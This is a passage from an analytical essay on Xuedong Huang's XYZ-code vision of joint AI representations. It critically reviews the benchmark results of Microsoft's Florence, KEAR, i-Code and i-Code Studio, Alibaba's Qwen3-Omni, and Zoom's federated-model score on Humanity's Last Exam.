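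| Finding the video that fits a description, first try (MSR-VTT) | 37.6% | 26.0% |

The first row is a "zero-shot" test, in which the model gets no examples from the benchmark. It compares each photograph with the written names of 1,000 categories and picks the closest. Florence's exact score was 83.74 per cent, and the right category was among its top five 97.18 per cent of the time. CLIP scored 76.2 per cent, but it had trained on 400 million pairs, fewer than half as many as Florence, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the new objective and how much from more data. The rival that beat Florence after training on ImageNet had more than three times as many parameters and more than three times as much data.

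The video-search result is the best evidence for Huang's idea of transfer. Florence came first and CLIP second, ahead of models trained on video, although both had learned only from still images and text. The best of the video-trained models found the right clip 18.7 per cent of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the video collections were less rich and varied than the image data. Even if so, what Florence and CLIP learned from still images carried over well to video.

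Florence transferred much less well to unusual subjects. Without task-specific examples, it scored 13.4 at detecting chess pieces and 15.3 at detecting blood cells, while a detector trained on those images scored 80.7 and 62.6. Given five examples of each of five chest X-ray conditions, it identified the correct one 29.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

In XYZ terms, Florence covers text and the visual half of Y. It does not process sound, its language tests were in English, and Yuan and colleagues left depth estimation for later. Its narrow lead in question answering also relied on a language model from outside the shared space. Florence shows that one image encoder can support many visual tasks, which is a useful part of Huang's plan but well short of combining text, the senses and many languages, as he proposed at the centre of his diagram.

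### KEAR and outside knowledge

In his 2020 essay, Huang wrote that human-like learning requires outside knowledge, but he did not explain how a model should get it. KEAR (Knowledgeable External Attention for commonsense Reasoning), a system he co-wrote the following year, simply finds relevant facts and pastes them into the question. *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of KEAR on multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge.

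One of the questions is "What is a treat that your dog will enjoy?" The options are salad, petted, affection, bone and lots of attention. DeBERTa, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, chose "lots of attention" when it worked alone. KEAR consults three sources for each option:

- ConceptNet, a database of facts about everyday concepts, lists being petted, affection, bones and lots of attention as things that dogs desire.
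- Wiktionary, an online dictionary, defines bone as "a composite material making up the skeleton of most vertebrates".
- A search of the training questions finds "What do dogs like to eat?" with the answer "bones".

KEAR appends this text to the question and the option, and the language model scores the whole string. The model's ordinary attention mechanism, which lets every word influence the representation of every other, also covers the added facts, so the model's design does not have to change. KEAR picks the option with the highest score, in this case "bone".

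If ConceptNet has no direct link between the question and an option, KEAR uses the highest-scoring fact about the option. The score is ConceptNet's confidence in the fact multiplied by N/Nᵣ, where N is the number of facts about the option and Nᵣ is the number of those with the same type of relation as the fact being scored. For example, if an option has 12 facts, including six with the relation "is related to" and one with "is used for", KEAR multiplies the confidence of the "is used for" fact by 12 and that of each "is related to" fact by 2. This favours more specific information.

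The three sources complemented one another. On the questions Xu and colleagues used for tuning, a DeBERTa model with 418 million parameters scored 84.6 per cent alone, 85.1 with the dictionary, 86.7 with ConceptNet, 87.1 with the training questions and 91.2 with all three. The dog example hardly supports their claim that all three sources were critical to the answer, since the dictionary entry does not mention food and the retrieved question nearly gives the answer away.

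On the hidden test set, a majority vote of 39 KEAR models scored 89.4 per cent, and a majority vote of five people scored 88.9. A single KEAR model scored 86.1.

CommonsenseQA also suited this method unusually well because its makers built the questions from ConceptNet. Each question has four options that ConceptNet links to the subject by the same relation, and a fifth, wrong option that a crowd worker invented. A lookup in ConceptNet can therefore eliminate the invented option without any understanding of the question, as it probably did with "salad". The lookup cannot choose among the other four, so it does not explain the whole result, but ConceptNet might help less on questions from another source.

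Xu and colleagues present KEAR as an alternative to ever-larger models. They call the race for size unsustainable because huge models harm the environment and are hard to deploy and interpret. If the facts are stored outside the model, a smaller model can do well, developers can correct errors by editing the source, and users can see which facts the model received. As evidence, they cite GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and scored 73.0 per cent on the tuning questions after training for the task.

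This comparison exaggerates what outside knowledge contributed. The small DeBERTa model beat GPT-3 by 11.6 points without retrieval, and retrieval added another 6.6. The full system was not small either, since its 39 models together have about 29 billion parameters. The argument still has merit, because retrieval raised the accuracy of every model that Xu and colleagues tried it on, with little extra computation. Developers now routinely add retrieved text to a model's input, but they do this with very large models too, so retrieval has not replaced scaling.

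KEAR supports Huang's claim that models need outside knowledge, but it does not use the joint representation of text, images and languages that he envisaged. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI milestone*, the team handled questions in other languages by translating them into English, retrieving facts, and translating the facts back. That version used a chain of separate systems and took first place on a multilingual benchmark.

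### Florence as an Azure product

In March 2023 Huang announced a public preview of Florence in Azure's vision service. Customers could use it to caption and search images, remove backgrounds, summarise video and train custom models with a few pictures. Microsoft (2023) said that Reddit would use the service to caption hundreds of millions of images. Microsoft also said the model was trained on "billions" of text-image pairs, so the product probably used a later version than the one in the 2021 paper.

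A short passage in the announcement, headed "Innovate responsibly", refers readers to Microsoft's AI principles, says the company is committed to "developing AI systems that help make the world more accessible", and mentions heavy investment in technology and expertise for people working toward a sustainable and safe world. It contains no commitment to any particular test, error rate or restriction on use. Elsewhere the announcement promotes tracking people's movements "with responsible AI controls" but does not describe the controls. It also quotes a LinkedIn manager who looks forward to photo captions that name the company's chief executive, but does not mention the consent of people the software might identify.

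Microsoft's December 2021 post on Florence was similarly general. It cited principles that "put people first and benefit society", encouraged developers to follow them, and linked to guidance. Customers could use the post to find the rules, but not to judge whether Florence itself met them.

The service moved from preview to general availability in November 2023, after Huang had left for Zoom. Lu (2023), in *Announcing general availability of Azure AI Vision Image Analysis 4.0 API*, lists uses in LinkedIn, Word and the Windows Paint app, and says the service detects people without identifying them.

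### Florence-2 and the end of the service

Microsoft's researchers also moved away from adapters. In *Florence-2*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2023) criticise the first Florence for needing a special adapter and a large dataset for each task. Florence-2 uses one set of parameters to caption images and to detect and outline objects. A written instruction selects the task, and the model answers in text. To express locations as text, the team divided each image's width and height into 1,000 steps and added a "word" for each step, so four words define a box.

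To train Florence-2, Microsoft used specialised models to label 126 million images with 5.4 billion annotations, then filtered the labels and improved them over several rounds. Microsoft released Florence-2 for anyone to use, in versions with 232 million and 771 million parameters, as VentureBeat reported. Both are smaller than the original Florence. Huang did not co-write the Florence-2 paper.

On 25 September 2028, Microsoft will shut down the Azure service built on Florence. It is directing customers to GPT models and to Content Understanding, a service that also handles documents, audio and video. For matching images with text, it suggests either SigLIP, a Google model that learns from image-text pairs much as CLIP and Florence did, or a model from the company Cohere.

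## From one shared model to several combined models, 2022 to 2026

Florence connected pictures with text but could not process sound. In May 2022 a Microsoft group that included Huang added speech in *i-Code* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to give vision, speech and language a single representation. This was a direct attempt at part of what Huang had proposed two years earlier.

The first obstacle was a shortage of data. The obvious material for learning all three together is transcribed video, but the largest annotated video collection had 180 million clips, compared with 900 million captioned images. The team used the videos and added material that pairs only two kinds of input: 72.8 million captioned images from Florence's collection, 75,000 hours of transcribed English speech, and 500,000 spoken descriptions of short videos. If such pairs are enough, a model can connect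 three kinds of input without examples that contain all three. Huang's full plan would need this even more, because video with speech and text in many languages is scarcer.

### How i-Code combines its inputs

Yang and colleagues started with three pretrained encoders: a DeBERTa language model with 183 million parameters, a small video version of Florence's image encoder with 91 million, and the speech model WavLM with 315 million. They added a new fusion network of about 160 million parameters, which uses attention to let the three encoders' outputs influence one another.

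In attention, each piece of input (a word, a patch of a video frame, a slice of sound) produces a query q, a key k and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The weight that one piece gives to another depends on how well its query matches the other's key:

weight = exp(q·k / √d) / Σ exp(q·k′ / √d)

The sum runs over the keys k′ of all the pieces it may draw on, and d is the length of the lists. The new representation is the average of the values, using these weights.

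The team tried two arrangements. Merge-attention puts words, frames and sounds in one sequence, labels each piece with its type, and lets every piece draw on every other. Co-attention has separate weights for each type and works in two steps. A word, for example, draws first on the other words and then on the frames and sounds.

Suppose someone says "I'm fine" in a flat voice while frowning, and the word "fine" has a match score of 1 with the rest of the sentence, 2 with the voice and 1 with the face. Merge-attention turns these scores into weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The second step of co-attention weighs only the voice and face, at 0.73 and 0.27. Both methods move the representation of "fine" toward the speaker's tone of voice, which a text-only model does not receive.

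Part of the pretraining consisted of hiding some of the input and having the network predict it. For text, the team hid 30 per cent of the tokens. Pictures and sounds have no ready-made tokens, so other software first sorted small patches of each picture and short slices of each sound into a fixed list of types, and the network predicted the type of each hidden piece. The team hid half the patches in a frame and kept the same positions hidden over several frames so that the network couldn't copy the answer from the next one. In speech, 8 per cent of the time steps began a hidden stretch of ten steps. Allowing for overlaps, this hid a little over half of the recording.

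The rest is contrastive learning, which Florence had used for images and captions. i-Code applies it to three pairings, and training reduces a weighted sum of all six errors:

L = 0.5 L(text) + 0.6 L(vision) + L(speech) + L(vision, text) + L(vision, speech) + L(text, speech)

### What joint training added

The table gives percentage accuracy on five video tasks. For the middle column, Yang and colleagues skipped the joint pretraining and trained the encoders and a previously untrained fusion network directly on each task.

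| Task | Best earlier system | i-Code without joint pretraining | i-Code, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions (MOSEI) | 46.0 | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| Predicting whether a clip will get a laugh (UR-FUNNY) | 71.7 | 73.2 | 79.2 |
| Judging whether a statement fits a television clip (VIOLIN) | 69.4 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| Answering questions about how-to videos (How2QA) | 74.7 | 74.4 | 75.7 |
| Answering video questions that need background knowledge (KnowIT) | 78.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

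i-Code set a record on every task, but joint pretraining does not account for all of the gain. On emotions, 3.2 of the 4.2 points came without it, probably from better encoders. On humour, where timing and tone of voice matter, it supplied 6.0 of the 7.5 points. The last column also picks the best of several trained versions for each task, which flatters it a little. Neither form of attention won throughout. Pretraining on pairs alone matched or nearly matched pretraining on video everywhere except on humour, so the team's way around the shortage of video worked.

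Yang and colleagues also tested which inputs helped the model recognise emotions. Accuracy was 47.3 per cent with speech alone, 46.3 with text alone and 45.0 with vision alone. Combining text and speech raised it to 49.2. Adding vision raised it only to 49.4, a difference no larger than the usual variation between training runs. It also lowered F1, a measure that balances missed emotions against false ones, from 56.1 to 55.4.

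This is weak evidence of transfer, though, because a model that judges emotion better when given the speaker's voice may simply have more information. GLUE, a set of English reading tasks with no pictures or sound, is a closer test. i-Code averaged 89.0, compared with 88.6 for the DeBERTa encoder it started from. Earlier models trained on several kinds of input had done far worse on GLUE than plain language models (the best of them scored 78.0), so avoiding that loss was an achievement. But a gain of 0.4 points, with no figures for variation between runs, is weak evidence that training on pictures and sound improved i-Code's reading.

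i-Code did not reach the centre of Huang's diagram either. Its transcribed speech was English, GLUE is English, and Yang and colleagues describe no multilingual training or test. It joined X with both halves of Y and left out Z. Their paper does include a short statement of risks, which Huang's essay lacked: they warn that others could use the technology for video surveillance, and that it may inherit social bias from its training data.

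### Qwen3-Omni and the missing comparison

Single models now cover all three of Huang's categories. Qwen3-Omni, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2025, handles text in 119 languages, takes spoken input in 19 and produces speech in 10. It also accepts images and video. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a controlled comparison of a kind that Huang's essay lacked.

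Alibaba's model converts every 80 milliseconds of sound into one representation, does something similar for images, and feeds the results into a large language model in the same sequence as words, much as merge-attention does. The team first kept the language model fixed and trained the sound and image encoders to fit the representations it had already learned from text. They then trained everything together on about 2 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of them text.

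For comparison, the team pretrained three models of the same size: one on text, one on vision, and one on text, vision and sound. The combined model was trained on the same text and image data as the other two, on the same schedule. It beat the text model on 7 of 13 text benchmarks, lost on 5 and tied on 1. The average gain was about 0.7 points, half of it from a single coding test. It beat the vision model on 9 of 12 benchmarks and lost on 3, with an average gain of about 0.5 points.

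The team writes that joint training brings "mutual enhancement between different modalities", but a few lines later reports no measurable gain in language from adding pictures or sound. It does report that text substantially improves vision and audio, and that audio improves some kinds of image understanding. The published comparison has no audio-only model, so the claim about audio rests on internal experiments. The evidence supports the conclusion that joint training does not harm language, but not that it improves language. It suggests a small benefit for vision.

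Even "does no harm" applies best to the pretrained models. After further training for conversation, Qwen3-Omni scored below its text-only counterpart on 10 of 11 text benchmarks, including 76.0 against 90.0 on one set of logic puzzles. Differences in that later training may explain the gap, but customers use the finished model. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger successor that recognises speech in 113 languages and dialects, and again reports no loss against single-purpose Qwen models of the same size.

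An experiment from October 2026 comes closer to the transfer Huang had in mind, because a skill learned in one medium carried over to others. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* describes giving models of this type extra practice in reasoning with text alone. The models became better at reasoning about video and sound, and the practice took less computing than training on audio-visual material. However, they became worse at perceiving what the video and sound contained.

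### i-Code Studio

A year after i-Code, much of the same Microsoft group, again including Huang, took the opposite approach. *i-Code Studio* (Fang, Khademi and colleagues, 2023) presents software for connecting trained models without further training. They call a single model for all possible tasks "infeasible under current technology" and describe integrative AI, which here means combining several models, as "one important direction to approach AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do.

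A developer using i-Code Studio draws a chart in which each box is a model or a piece of data and each arrow passes one box's output to the next. One of the team's examples starts with a photograph of a man on a beach and the question "Which sport in this image is used for relaxation?" The steps are:

1. Florence writes a caption, "a man throwing a frisbee on a beach", and lists objects and tags such as "person", "frisbee" and "sand".
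2. The software puts this text and the question into one prompt.
3. ChatGPT reads the prompt and answers "Frisbee".

ChatGPT receives Florence's written description instead of the picture, so it can't use any detail the description omits. On 2,899 questions of this type, most of which need outside knowledge, the chain answered 60.59 per cent correctly. The best earlier system scored 58.76 per cent and people scored 77.99 per cent.

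The chain did much better at translating speech, the job Huang had in mind for the European Parliament. Microsoft's speech recogniser passed a transcript to its translation service, which passed English text to a speech synthesiser. Across 21 source languages, the English text scored 35.8 BLEU, against 13.3 for the best earlier system. For languages with little training data, the scores were 34.8 and 9.0. Three separate models could therefore do this job well without a joint representation. The result does not prove that chains are better in principle, because Microsoft's commercial services had probably trained on far more data than the research systems.

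The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* argues the opposite, that a single model responds faster than a chain of models and reasons better across sound and pictures. For example, a single model can keep tone of voice, which a transcript discards.

The Studio results are weak support for a claim about AGI. Fang and colleagues tested three tasks, and a developer had to design the chain for each. The system could not determine which models a new problem required. Their doubts about a single model also now look mistaken for ordinary text, images and sound, although no model yet does everything.

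### Federated AI at Zoom

Huang left for Zoom the month after the Studio paper appeared. Zoom built its assistant, AI Companion, around what it calls federated AI, which combines several companies' language models with Zoom's own. This is unrelated to federated learning, which trains one model on scattered data. In an early version, Zoom first gave a task to a cheaper model suited to it, and a component called the Z-scorer then rated the result. Zoom reported that, in its own blind test, its system made over 20 per cent fewer errors than GPT-4 in meeting recaps and 60 per cent fewer in lists of next steps.

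In late 2025, Huang (2025) announced in *Zoom AI sets new state-of-the-art benchmark on Humanity's Last Exam* that Zoom's AI had scored 48.1 per cent, against 45.8 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro with tools. The benchmark has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, which experts around the world wrote to be hard for AI (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

Huang calls the method "explore–verify–federate". Several models generate lines of reasoning and critique one another's, and the system pursues the most promising ones instead of producing very long arguments. A verification stage then uses everything gathered so far to reach an answer. The Z-scorer selects or refines outputs.

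Suppose a selector chooses between the answers of two models, each of which answers 45 per cent of the questions correctly. Both are right on the same 35 per cent, and exactly one is right on another 20 per cent. If the selector picks the correct answer in a fraction *a* of the cases where only one model is right, the total score is 35 + 20*a* per cent. Picking at random gives 45 per cent, no better than either model alone. Picking correctly in 65 per cent of those cases gives 48 per cent, and a perfect selector gives 55 per cent. To score higher, the models would have to correct each other and find answers that neither had at first.

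Huang also argued for small specialised models in the announcement. He said Zoom can tune them for a particular job and update them easily, and that they respond quickly and cost less to run. These are sensible reasons for a company that summarises many meetings, but the benchmark does not test them. In a second post in *Zoom AI*, Huang (2025) identifies the models behind the 48.1 per cent as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, two of the largest commercial systems of the time.

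That post, from 29 December, reported a rise to 53.0 per cent after Zoom replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2. It also reported that GPT-5 and Gemini combined scored 76.3 per cent on DeepSearchQA, a test of long web searches, compared with 59.4 for GPT-5 alone and 56.6 for Gemini alone. This is Huang's best evidence for orchestration, but he does not report how either model performs alone in the same workflow, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts and checking rather than from mixing models. He gives no cost per question, and acknowledges that Zoom still had to reduce the delay before customers could benefit fully.

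The announcement drew complaints that Zoom was taking credit for other companies' work. Griffin (2026), in *Zoom AI smashes the world's best AI models*, quotes AI engineer Max Rumpf, who wrote that Zoom had "strung together API calls to Gemini, GPT, Claude et al." Rumpf thought combining models was smart, but objected that Zoom's social media post obscured who had trained the models and that customers would gain more from better search of their call transcripts. Exoria AI founder Ryan Pream dismissed the result as noise. Developer Hongcheng Zhu replied that winners of data-science contests routinely combine models.

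Rumpf's complaint about credit does not fit Huang's blog post, in which Huang thanks OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and says their work made the result possible. Rumpf's point about dependence is harder to answer, since a better model from OpenAI raised Zoom's score by 4.9 points within three weeks. Huang would count this in the system's favour, because no single model is best at everything, the best one keeps changing, and a company that can swap models benefits from every supplier's progress. Both views are accurate. The score measures how well Zoom combines models, and is only weak evidence of its ability to build them.

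Zoom's record lasted less than six weeks. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1 per cent on 5 February 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 at 54.7 in April, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 56.0 in July. These single models overtook Zoom's combination of older ones, although a combination of the new models might do better still. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy tests and uses a revised version, HLE-Diamond, in its main index.

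Neither of Huang's 2025 posts mentions XYZ-code, so connecting them to it is an inference, though one with some basis. Huang's Microsoft teams had often combined models to raise a score, as they did for the 2018 translation system and KEAR. i-Code Studio later used the name "integrative AI" for chains of finished models, and in the 2020 essay Huang had already compared AI abilities to movable type that people could rearrange. Federated AI fits that comparison well but fits the three overlapping circles poorly, because GPT-5 and Gemini each keep their own internal representation and Zoom receives only their output.
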